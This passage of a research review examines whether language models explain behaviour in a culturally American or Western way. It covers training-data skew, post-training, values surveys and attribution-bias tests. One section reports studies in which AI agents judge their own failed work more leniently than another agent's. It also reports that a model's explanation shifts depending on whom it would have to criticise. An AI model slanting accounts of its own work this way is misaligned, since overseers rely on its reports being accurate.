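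The skew is also social, even within one country. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a quality filter to American high-school newspapers and found that it favoured those from richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

Developers now also use language models to judge text at this stage. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the FineWeb-Edu collection was built by having a Llama model score 450,000 web pages for educational value, then using a classifier trained on those scores to remove about 92% of the text. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the remaining text leans towards science, academic writing and knowledge articles.

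How all this affects explanations is conjecture, but genre probably matters. An encyclopedia article about exam failure would list poor teaching, poverty, anxiety and lack of sleep, but not laziness. A newspaper report about one offender, at least in English, is more likely to describe his temper. People on advice forums write at length about what someone's former boyfriend was thinking. A filter that keeps encyclopedic prose and drops blogs could therefore make a model sound more situational without making it less American. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts training text by topic and format and shows how quality filtering changes the mix. This would help to test the idea, but someone would still have to classify the causes that the documents give.

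The mix of genres also varies by language. *propella-1* (2026) compares text in six European languages from FineWeb-2, which uses the same procedure for every language, and finds that the proportion of commercial text and the types of content differ. If a model explained the same event differently in Finnish and in French, the reason might be that its training data contained more shop pages in one of them.

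Text in small languages comes from an especially narrow range of sources. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model could therefore learn how to explain misfortune in such a language largely from biblical texts such as the Book of Job.

### Text that nobody wrote in that language

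Some of the text in other languages was translated from English. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examines the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used multilingual collection, and finds that at least 29.8% of the documents appear to be machine translations and another 21.9% are in Hebrew.

Developers may soon deliberately add translations to training data on a much larger scale. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. Their Maltese text is 182 times as large as the Maltese part of the biggest comparable collection of native text. In a comparison across five languages, models trained on translations matched the benchmark scores of models trained on native writing with about 72% less text.

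Native text still gave better results on Norwegian idioms and local knowledge. Translation changes the words but keeps the content, so if an American writes a post blaming a student's laziness, the Maltese version contains the same explanation. Developers could easily overlook this because many standard benchmarks are also translated from English. Translation can also increase the share of non-English text in a model's training data without increasing the share of non-English explanations.

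### Who writes the example answers and who rates them

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but that text shows the model how to answer. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined the post-training data of several open models. One set of example answers, UltraChat, was 99.9% English. Another, used for the model Tülu, was about 87% English, and most of its non-English text came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Language models generated much of the text in both sets.

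The ratings often came from a model as well. For three of the four assistants that Ryan and colleagues concentrated on, GPT-4 had judged which answers were better. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on ratings from people. OpenAI had described the raters for its early model InstructGPT, who were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, but most later collections of human ratings didn't include this information. Where GPT-4 did the rating, human taste influenced the assistant indirectly, through people who had helped train GPT-4.

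More recent material still favors American wording. Nayeem and Rafiei also checked 21 public post-training datasets and found that American forms were the majority in every one, at 76% overall and 81% in the datasets used for preferences, ratings and safety. Some developers draw their examples more widely. The post-training mix for *Apertus*, for example, includes 149 languages.

Raters could change how a model explains people's behavior without having any view about culture. Suppose a user asks why his sister failed her exam, and a rater compares two answers. One says she was probably lazy, and the other lists stress, bad teaching and family worries and suggests talking to her. Most raters, whether in Texas or Seoul, would surely choose the second because it is kinder and doesn't judge a stranger. Thousands of such choices would teach the model to give situational reasons. It would then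 look less American than its training text, even though the raters might be Americans who privately think the sister is lazy.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is the most direct way to separate the effects of the two stages. Ryan and colleagues did this in 2024 with small models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. They used 245 survey questions that asked for opinions on social and political issues, rather than explanations, and measured how close each model's spread of answers was to that of people in each of seven countries.

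On a scale where 100 means identical answers, the Llama 2 base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans. After post-training, it was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The base model was already closer to Americans than to Jordanians, by 0.3 points, and to Americans than to the Chinese, by 1.4. Post-training widened these gaps to 4.5 and 3.1 points. The model's closeness to Americans relative to Germans and Australians did not change significantly, and the other models showed a similar pattern. The shifts are small, but they went in the same direction with different example answers and different raters, so they probably don't come from a quirk of one dataset.

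Another of their tests separates the effect of training on example answers from the effect of training on ratings. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and tried to name the secret word. The base models did equally badly with all three groups. Training one of the Mistral models on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians, and the later training on ratings changed its accuracy much less. The test measures comprehension, but it suggests that auditing only the raters would miss much of the effect of post-training.

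Later evidence is limited. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave an American and a Chinese model psychological tasks and got almost uniformly cheerful answers to some of the tasks about emotions. They attribute this to training on human ratings, which is plausible, since raters tend to like cheerful assistants. But they list no base models among those they tested, so the cheerfulness could have come from an earlier stage of training.

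### One set of concepts for many languages

A bilingual person may have learned two ways of explaining, one with each language. Whether a multilingual model has done so depends partly on how it stores what it learns. Hu and colleagues summarise recent studies of models' internal workings, which suggest that models use largely the same neurons for different languages, and that they work in a shared, English-leaning set of concepts before producing words in the language of the prompt.

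In 2024 Chris Wendler and others had Llama 2 models translate single words, for example from French into Chinese, and decoded each intermediate layer as if it were the last. The English word often appeared in the middle layers before the Chinese one replaced it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced how a Claude model names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same internal components represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the smallness component with a different one, the answer changed to match in every language.

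If this shared part determines the reason a model gives for a failed exam, the model will give the same reason in Chinese as in English. Training text that is a few percent Chinese might then be enough to teach the model the language without teaching it to explain things as Chinese writers do.

But a model with shared concepts can still use different ones at different times. The bicultural students presumably had one concept of laziness and one of family duty, and pictures changed which of them came to mind. A prompt in Chinese could have the same effect on a model. The experiments used opposites and single-word translations, which have a right answer in every language, unlike the question of why a friend stopped calling.

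The lean towards English may not be universal either. Takase and Honda gave models maths problems in 11 languages and had them reason in English, Chinese or Japanese. Llama 3.1 did best in English, with 66% correct compared with 55% in Chinese. Qwen 2.5, which was trained on much more Chinese, did slightly better in Chinese (78%) than in English (75%). It is therefore risky to assume that what holds for Llama holds for a Chinese model, although these scores don't show what happens inside the models.

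### From sources to behaviour

Predictions about a model based on its training material can be wrong, as one case shows. Ryan and colleagues examined the scoring model that developers had used to train an assistant called Starling. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked countries by how highly it scored answers that named them. For the countries that Gallup had also asked about, the ranking closely matched the views of American adults in 2017, with a correlation of 0.93.

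The scoring model ranked countries much as Americans do, but Starling's own ranking barely resembled that ranking and stayed close to that of the Mistral base model it was built on. This is probably because Starling's training had included few questions of this kind. Auditing only the scores would therefore have led to the wrong prediction. American spelling, news reports and translated forum posts could likewise lead a model to explain things as Americans do, but only the model's own answers can show whether they did.

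## Survey comparisons between models and national populations

Atari and colleagues' 2023 paper *Which Humans?* compared answers to World Values Survey questions from one of OpenAI's GPT models with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Much of the later work on whose answers a model's answers resemble builds on this study. Interviewers had collected the human answers between 2017 and 2022, mostly face to face, from nationally representative samples of adults. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 262 variables, on subjects including religion, happiness, trust and migration. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model, roughly the number of people the survey interviews in a country.

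These answers are about values, not causes. Across all the variables, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, then to a group made up of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. Uruguay's closeness is surprising because it is a Spanish-speaking country in South America, and it suggests that English text can't fully explain the pattern.

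### Two correlations, one after the other

The study's best-known result is a correlation of −0.70 between countries' similarity to the model and their cultural distance from the United States. A country's similarity score is the correlation between its average answers and the model's average answers across all the questions. The score is high if people in the country tend to give high answers where the model does and low answers where it does. The measure of cultural distance is an index that Michael Muthukrishna and others published in 2020.

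In the invented example below, a model's average answers to four questions are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Similarity to the model | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Country Q | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Country R | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Country S | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.8. It is not closer to −1 because R is farther from the United States than Q but more similar to the model. In the real data, the correlation across the 49 countries with a distance score was −0.70, so distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation in similarity.

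The first step does not account for how high or low a country's answers are overall. If everyone in country P answered half a point lower on every question, P's similarity would still be 0.8. The −0.70 therefore shows which countries' patterns of answers resemble the model's more, but not whether any country's answers are close to the model's.

The two steps are also not fully independent, because Muthukrishna's index is itself based on answers to earlier rounds of the World Values Survey. If the model's answers resemble Americans', countries whose answers differ from Americans' will almost inevitably differ from the model too.

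Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with the United Nations' Human Development Index and with income per person (0.85 for both). Its correlation with the share of people who use the internet was 0.69. The model's answers may therefore reflect wealth as much as American culture. This would fit the web archive's skew towards rich countries. But rich countries also tend to have more schooling, more people online and values closer to American ones, so the correlations can't show which of these factors matters.

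### Where newer models fall

Many later studies use a map of values by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places each country by its residents' answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of homosexuality and trust in strangers. In 2024 Yan Tao and others found that five GPT models were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map.

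Newer models still fall on the Western side. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical human, and its answers placed it among the Catholic countries of Europe. These aren't quite default answers, because the prompt assigns the model a role. Taken literally, answering as a typical human means estimating what most people think, and Catholic Europe is a poor estimate because most people live in Asia and Africa.

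*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that the answers of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, leaned American. It prompted the model to answer as "an average person", without naming a country, and measured the total distance between its answers and those of people in six countries.

| | Distance from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| France | 153 |
| Iran | 154 |
| India | 168 |
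| Japan | 252 |
| China | 258 |

The model's answers were about five times as far from those of China, where its developer is based, as from those of the United States. They were also as far from France's as from Iran's, so in this comparison "American" describes them better than "Western" does. The comparison covered only six countries, and Canada or Australia might have been closer still had they been included.

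Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place twelve models on the map, including five aimed at East Asian or Arabic-speaking users. All ten models they could place landed in the self-expression half. Most of the twelve are small or a few years old, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the main exception. The table shows five of them.

| | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular |
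|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Alibaba) | 1.81 | 3.96 |

GPT-4o is 0.8 units from the larger Qwen model and 3.1 units from the smaller version of GPT-4o. The two Qwen models are 4.8 units apart, so the developer's country is a poor guide to a model's position.

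### What a change of wording does

Such large differences between models could reflect different values, but they could also be partly noise. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore asked the questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones, with ten ways of describing the respondent in each. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between real countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

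They then calculated a ratio of noise to signal for each model and question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, plus their standard deviation when the prompt is reworded. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first on 25 of 29 rewordings.

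Khan and colleagues found the same problem with smaller changes. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of different countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The available options can also create a preference. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries, and it again ranked the countries when it had no neutral option. When they added one, the model chose "no preference" in every comparison. A model asked to blame either the student or the examiner for a failed exam might likewise seem to have a view that it would never express unprompted.

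These results are a good reason to distrust claims that a model is closer to Canada than to Germany, or that one model is more American than another, but they are much weaker evidence against the Western lean. The denominator of Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio measures how much models differ from each other, so models that all give similar Western answers will have a high ratio even if they are all far from Pakistan. On average, the friendly and combative tones also moved models further towards self-expression, so a different choice of tone wouldn't have removed the lean. Khan and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that such tests are invalid in principle.

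Still, nearly all these tests use multiple-choice questions in English, and the lean might be weaker in other languages or in conversation. Refusals also limit the tests. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place either model on the map. People in different countries disagree especially strongly on these subjects, so a study that drops the refused questions loses some of its most useful evidence.

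### Farther from every country than countries are from each other

Atari and colleagues found GPT to be an outlier on the two combinations of survey answers that captured the third and fourth most variation. On the top two, which together captured 34% of the variation, GPT was again near the WEIRD countries.

A much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models are now often outliers. It converted the answers of 106 models and about 95,000 people into scores on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart on a measure that accounts for both the average answer and the spread. Most of the models were farther than that from their nearest country, like the model in the invented table of countries A, B and C.

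A model that differs from every country's average may still resemble some individuals. The average respondent's distance from the world average was 0.527, compared with 0.608 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.974 for GPT-5 and 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 was not much more unusual than the average respondent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly three times as far from the world average. Zhang and colleagues also sorted people into five types. Most of the leading models were closest to the rarest type, the roughly one in ten respondents who highly valued excitement, power and independence.

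The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models answered in 625 designed scenarios while the people answered a survey. That difference may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since *Which Humans?* found an outlier without using such scenarios.

Models' answers also tend to vary less than people's. In 11 of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, answers varied less than in the most uniform national group. Abels and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers per prompt from Gemma 4, and many of them fell on the same points of the map. The 1,000 answers that Atari and colleagues sampled are therefore much less like answers from 1,000 people than they might seem.

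The problem is smaller for some subjects. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten models answer for ten countries and compared agreement among the models with agreement among people. On religion, the models' shared answers mostly matched the human ones, but the models agreed more strongly than people did. On happiness, the models agreed less than people did in countries with little ethnic diversity. The prompts named countries, so the results are only indirect evidence about the answers models give by default.

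Low variation in a model's answers matters for explanations even when its typical answer is right. Suppose 60% of people in a country would blame a student for failing an exam and 40% would blame her circumstances. A model that always blames the student gives the country's most common answer, but its users never see the explanation that the other 40% would have given.

### Swedes, Protestants and people with doctorates

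National averages also hide differences between social groups. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The questions were in English and the prompts named no country or persona, so the models gave their default answers. They asked each model every question 20 times and used its most frequent answer.

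For each person and question, they calculated an alignment score:

$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

Here *R* is the number of answer options. If a person chooses 2 and the model chooses 4 on a five-point question, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Each person's score with each model is the average over the questions. The table shows some differences between groups, averaged over the ten models, with the higher-scoring group first.

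| | Difference in alignment score |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

These differences are small. On a five-point question, 0.090 is a little under half a point and 0.039 is about a fifth of a point. But most indicators of social class show the same pattern. Scores were higher among people with more education, higher incomes or white-collar jobs, and among people who grew up without money troubles. People with doctorates scored noticeably higher than people with master's degrees.

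Age had no consistent effect. The youngest and oldest people had the lowest scores when averaged over the models, but whether a model's answers were closer to those of the young or the old depended mostly on the model.

In the European study, people interested in politics scored higher than people who weren't, and religious people scored lower than non-religious people. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the religious difference may come from questions about gender equality and gay rights, where most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights. The clearer evidence on whether models lean left or right comes from an older American study from 2023, in which Shibani Santurkar and others found that models' opinions disproportionately matched those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people.

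People living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in cities. People who spent the most time online had high scores, as one would expect if they write much of the training text, but so did people who spent little or no time online. These two results are inconsistent with the idea that the model answers like an educated city dweller who is always online, and nobody seems to have a good explanation for them.

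Differences in social make-up did not explain the gaps between countries. The gaps barely changed when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of education, income, religion and other social characteristics. Swedes, for example, are not closer to the models just because more of them went to university. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in people's scores, at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

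On a narrower set of 21 questions about abstract personal values, country mattered much less for most of the models. Whether a model seems to resemble a nation or a class thus depends partly on the questions asked. Nationality may be a useful comparison for explanations if they resemble opinions on public issues, but education or occupation may be a better one if they resemble personal values.

A model can also score high by choosing the middle of the scale. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score (0.745), tended to do this. On a five-point question, the middle answer scores at least 0.6 against any person's answer, while an answer at either end can score as low as 0.2. Wightman and colleagues concluded that extreme answers could not account for their main findings, though such answers may explain part of the pattern for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

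### Shampoo, hair and beards

Two other tasks in *Which Humans?* are closer to explanation than the survey is. The first, the triad task, resembles the one in which Chinese children grouped a woman with a child. Given shampoo, hair and a beard, analytic thinkers tend to pair the hair with the beard because they belong to the same category. Holistic thinkers tend to pair the hair with the shampoo because shampoo is used on hair.

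Atari and colleagues gave 20 such triads to GPT 1,100 times and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. Its choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Researchers interviewed the Mapuche in person, but all the other human samples came from a website, whose visitors probably had more schooling than their compatriots.

Hu and colleagues later gave a similar task to GPT-4o and to ERNIE 4.5, a Chinese model, in both English and Chinese, with 100 runs in each condition. The responses did not differ by developer's country or prompt language in the way that Americans and East Asians differ, and across all their tasks the American models often looked holistic. The 2023 result may therefore describe one model better than it describes language models in general.

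Base models may relate words by category more than people do. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, compared small and mid-sized models with people on 2,539 sets of three words. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", but in all the base models the internal representation of "cat" was closer to that of "rat". This is a single example, and most of the models agreed with the majority of people about as often as an individual person does. Post-training greatly improved agreement in some model families, which suggests that it could weaken a preference for categories before users see an answer.

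The University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) also casts doubt on the contrast between human populations that the triad task relies on. If Morris and colleagues' narrower account is right, we can learn little about how someone explains a student's failure from whether they pair hair with a beard.

For the second task, Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways in which an average person might identify themselves, starting with "I am". People in WEIRD countries tend to complete such sentences with personal attributes, such as being hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention roles and family ties. Over 1,100 runs, GPT's lists were similar to how WEIRD people describe themselves.

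This result is the closest of these to attribution, because describing people by their traits makes it easier to explain their behavior by those traits. For example, calling a student "hard-working" suggests that she passed because she works hard, while calling her an "eldest daughter" could suggest that she failed because she had to look after her grandmother. But the human participants described themselves, whereas GPT described someone else, and the task included no behavior to explain.

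### From values to other questions

Models that resemble Americans on a values survey can differ from them on other measures. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions on United Nations votes with those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States was the least similar of the five to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. On votes from this century, these three models were closest to Russia on one measure and to China on another. DeepSeek was closest to France. The United States often votes with a small minority in the General Assembly, so a model that tends to favour resolutions will appear dissimilar to it whatever the model's values are.

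A person's values can differ from what their explanations would suggest, as with the dutiful father, but the two may be more closely linked in national averages. Americans, for example, are on average both more individualist than Indians and more likely to explain behaviour by character. If models took on a whole national pattern at once, the surveys would be decent evidence of how they explain behaviour, but the UN votes and the mixed triad results make that assumption look doubtful.

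Requests for advice are closer to what people ask chatbots than survey questions are. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 responses by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini to personal dilemmas, covering ten countries and seven languages, against World Values Survey results. Overall, the responses were more individualist than the survey answers, and the difference was largest for Nigeria. For Japan, the responses were less individualist, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype of the country. The individualist lean was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

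These responses are written text, so they avoid some of the problems of multiple-choice questions, but the scores still measure values. For example, a chatbot might give individualist advice by telling a woman in Lagos to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. The individualism score wouldn't show whether the chatbot explained the parents' objection by their duties to the wider family or by their stubbornness.

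## Tests of whether models credit the person or the situation

Unlike the values surveys, *Talent or Luck?* asks models to choose causes. For this study Raj and colleagues put about 140,000 prompts to three main models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

Each prompt describes a success or a failure in one sentence and offers four explanations. In one prompt, a woman fails to qualify for a national maths competition. The model can answer that she practised too little, that she struggled with the concepts, that the questions were unusually hard, or that none of the topics she had prepared came up. GPT-4o wrote the 400 prompt templates, which cover ten areas of life, including school, sport and medicine. The researchers then filled in names and a nationality, race or religion,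 so that the same event happens to Liam, who is American, and to Wei, who is Chinese.

As before, *d* is the probability of the inner causes minus that of the outer ones. Invented probabilities for the maths competition show how it can differ between success and failure:

| | Effort | Ability | Difficulty | Luck | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| She failed to qualify | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

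This imaginary model attributes her success to her and her failure to the competition. Raj and colleagues report that real models tend to do the same. But the three models differ so much that the overall tendency describes none of them very well. Aya-Expanse explained both successes and failures mainly by difficulty and luck. Qwen and Llama relied most on effort and least on difficulty, though Qwen also often explained failures by luck.

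### Larger models and other complications

Raj and colleagues also compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more it favoured causes inside the person. The smallest was especially likely to attribute failures to circumstances, while the largest cited outside causes more for success than for failure, the opposite of the study's main result.

Larger models may have absorbed more of the American habit of explaining by character, but the results have other possible explanations. The three Llama models come from different releases, so their post-training may differ as well as their size. The study's sample prompts also list effort first and luck last. If all the prompts did so, a small model that tended to pick later options would seem to favour circumstances. The smallest model may also be bad at such questions, since in a separate set of tests from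 2024 it failed to choose any option a third of the time.

The nationality of the person in the story also mattered. The models often blamed Russians, French people, Germans, Japanese people and Koreans for their own failures. This list doesn't follow the usual division between East and West. It also doesn't show whose way of explaining the models have learned, since an American can be harsher on Germans than on Italians and still explain both the way Americans do.

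Some of the variation is noise. When the researchers changed "a Chinese" to "who is Chinese" and made similar changes for the other nationalities, Llama-3.3-70B usually chose the same explanation as before. But in the sports stories, it did so 94% of the time for Americans and only 80% for Africans, so small differences between nationalities are hard to trust, particularly for people from Africa.

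Many of the failure templates also hint at the cause. One student forgot to submit her essay and another missed several classes before a test, so it is reasonable to blame them. A sculptor's work was damaged before the exhibition, which suggests bad luck. A model could interpret all of these sensibly and get a score that reflects GPT-4o's templates more than the model's own habits.

A test with two people in each story is harder to explain away. Here Raj and colleagues calculated how far a second person changed the score for the first:

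$$\Delta d = d_{\text{alone}} - d_{\text{paired}}$$

If *d* is −0.30 when a woman fails alone and 0.10 when someone else fails too, Δ*d* is −0.40, and the model's explanations have moved towards blaming her. All three models tended to shift this way for failures, which is odd because another person's failure is some evidence that the task was hard.

### What four options leave out

Raj and colleagues give the example of Mary, who won no award in a maths competition because she never entered it. None of the four causes fits, and family duties, as in the example of the sick grandmother, are not on the list either. The test also forces a person who thinks that the exam was hard and that Mary was lazy to decide which matters more, and a model that would normally mention both has to divide its probability between them.

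Because "she worked hard" and "she is gifted" count equally towards *d*, it also hides the difference between effort and ability. Llama-3.3-70B preferred effort to talent as an explanation of success. People can change how hard they work, and East Asians tend to see dispositions as more changeable than Americans do, so a preference for effort could be a sign of an East Asian pattern even when *d* looks American. It could equally reflect the encouraging tone of an assistant.

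The study's biggest limitation for this report is that no people answered the questions. Raj and colleagues wanted to know whether models treat social groups unequally, which they could test by comparing a model's answers with one another. Someone would have to give Americans and Koreans the same four options before we could say that *d* is close to the American or the Korean figure.

### The same act as actor and as observer

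People often credit themselves with their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. Raj and colleagues describe their overall result as consistent with attribution theory, but the people in their stories are strangers to the model. A typical American observer would probably attribute a stranger's failure to something about the stranger. When a model blames circumstances instead, it explains the stranger's failure the way people more often explain their own.

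*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including both this one and the fundamental attribution error. Each model took 1,000 tests per bias, all set in the working lives of managers. Each test for the attribution error describes a controversial action twice, once with the model as the person who did it and once with the model as an observer. Both versions offer the same dispositional and situational explanations, and the model answers on a seven-point scale. The score is highest if the model cites the situation when it is the actor and character when it is the observer.

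GPT-4o scored 0.18 on this test, where 0 means no bias and 1 the maximum. It scored 0.59 on the test for self-serving bias, in which the model learned that it had succeeded or failed at a task. Whether the outcome was good or bad thus made much more difference than who had acted. The score is usually the difference between two answers divided by the larger one, so 0.18 is roughly the difference between a 6 and a 5, and 0.59 is roughly the difference between a 7 and a 3.

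The first of these tests measures the gap between how actors and observers explain behavior, which is not quite what its name suggests. A model that explained everyone's behavior by character would constantly commit the fundamental attribution error but score zero, because its explanations would show no such gap. The gap is doubtful even in people. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis found almost none on average, although it did appear for negative events.

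Newer models also show the gap, at least when explaining failures by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 200 records of ambiguous failures, such as a program that might have failed because of a bug or a vague request. They showed each record to a model twice, once as a review of its own work and once as an audit of another agent's, and made it choose an internal or an external cause. The agent worked for a human user in half of the records and with another agent in the other half. The table shows how often four of the six models chose the internal cause.

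| | With a user, own work | With a user, another's work | With an agent, own work | With an agent, another's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Every model judged another agent's work more harshly than its own. In the cases with two agents, GPT-5.1 became harsher as an auditor 23% of the time and more lenient only 3% of the time, whereas random changes would have gone in both directions about equally.

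GPT-5.1 almost never blamed the user in records involving a human user, even when reviewing its own work, but it often blamed the other party in records where that party was an agent. Training to be polite to users would predict this difference, but no national habit of explanation would. GPT-5.1 also wrote the records, so it may have made the agents' mistakes more obvious when a user was involved. However, GPT-5 blamed the user more often when given the same records. These cases are very different from a student failing an exam, but they suggest that a model's answer may depend on whom it would have to criticise.

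### A doctor who reports fraud

Models can also judge people charitably without excusing them. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated the doctor's motives and moral character on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those from two groups of 125 and 742 people. The prompts gave the models ages, genders and student status to match the people's, so the models' ratings are not quite their default answers.

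The models' ratings largely matched people's on which doctor was the better person but differed on why the doctor had spoken up. Among people in the smaller group, reporting the fraud left ratings of the doctor's wish to help others almost unchanged (−0.01 points), but it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. It also raised people's suspicion that the doctor wanted to harm a colleague by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings of that motive rose less or fell. Across the whole design, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.91 points lower and hostility 1.07 points lower.

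Kindness, greed and spite are all causes inside the doctor, so a score like *d* would treat them alike. A model could match Americans exactly on *d* and still rate people's motives much more favourably. The models also rated duty 0.70 points higher than people did, and the gap was even larger for the wish to help. A generally favourable view of the doctor accounts for both gaps, so the higher duty ratings need not mean that the models resemble the Hindus in Miller's study, who explained behaviour by obligations.

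Wu and Dreher list training text, post-training, the reading of the prompt and the use of the rating scale as possible causes, but their data don't distinguish between them. The scale is a concern because the models gave the maximum rating on every question about duty in 45% to 71% of their responses. But use of the scale can't easily explain why reporting the fraud made people's judgments more suspicious and the models' judgments more admiring.

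### Responsibility and blame

A soldier who injures someone by firing a shell under orders may not deserve much blame, even though he caused the injury. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models how much responsibility and how much blame people in such stories deserved, on a four-point scale from "no" to "high". The stories came from classic psychology scenarios and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The test had 7,639 questions in English and Chinese.

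The comparison judgements came from two social psychologists fluent in both languages. Yu and colleagues dropped the 13% of questions on which the two experts disagreed. This gives each remaining question a clear answer but removes the cases where reasonable people differ, which may also be where cultures differ. The experts also had instructions to consider knowledge, control and duty, factors much like those in attribution theory. A model that matches their judgements is judging like a trained psychologist who follows the guidelines, and most people in China or America may judge differently.

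Grok-4.3 did best, agreeing exactly with the experts on 58% of questions. Among the open models, agreement rose with size. Exact agreement doesn't show whether a model's errors are too harsh or too lenient, so this trend neither supports nor contradicts the finding that larger Llama models tend to credit the person rather than the situation.

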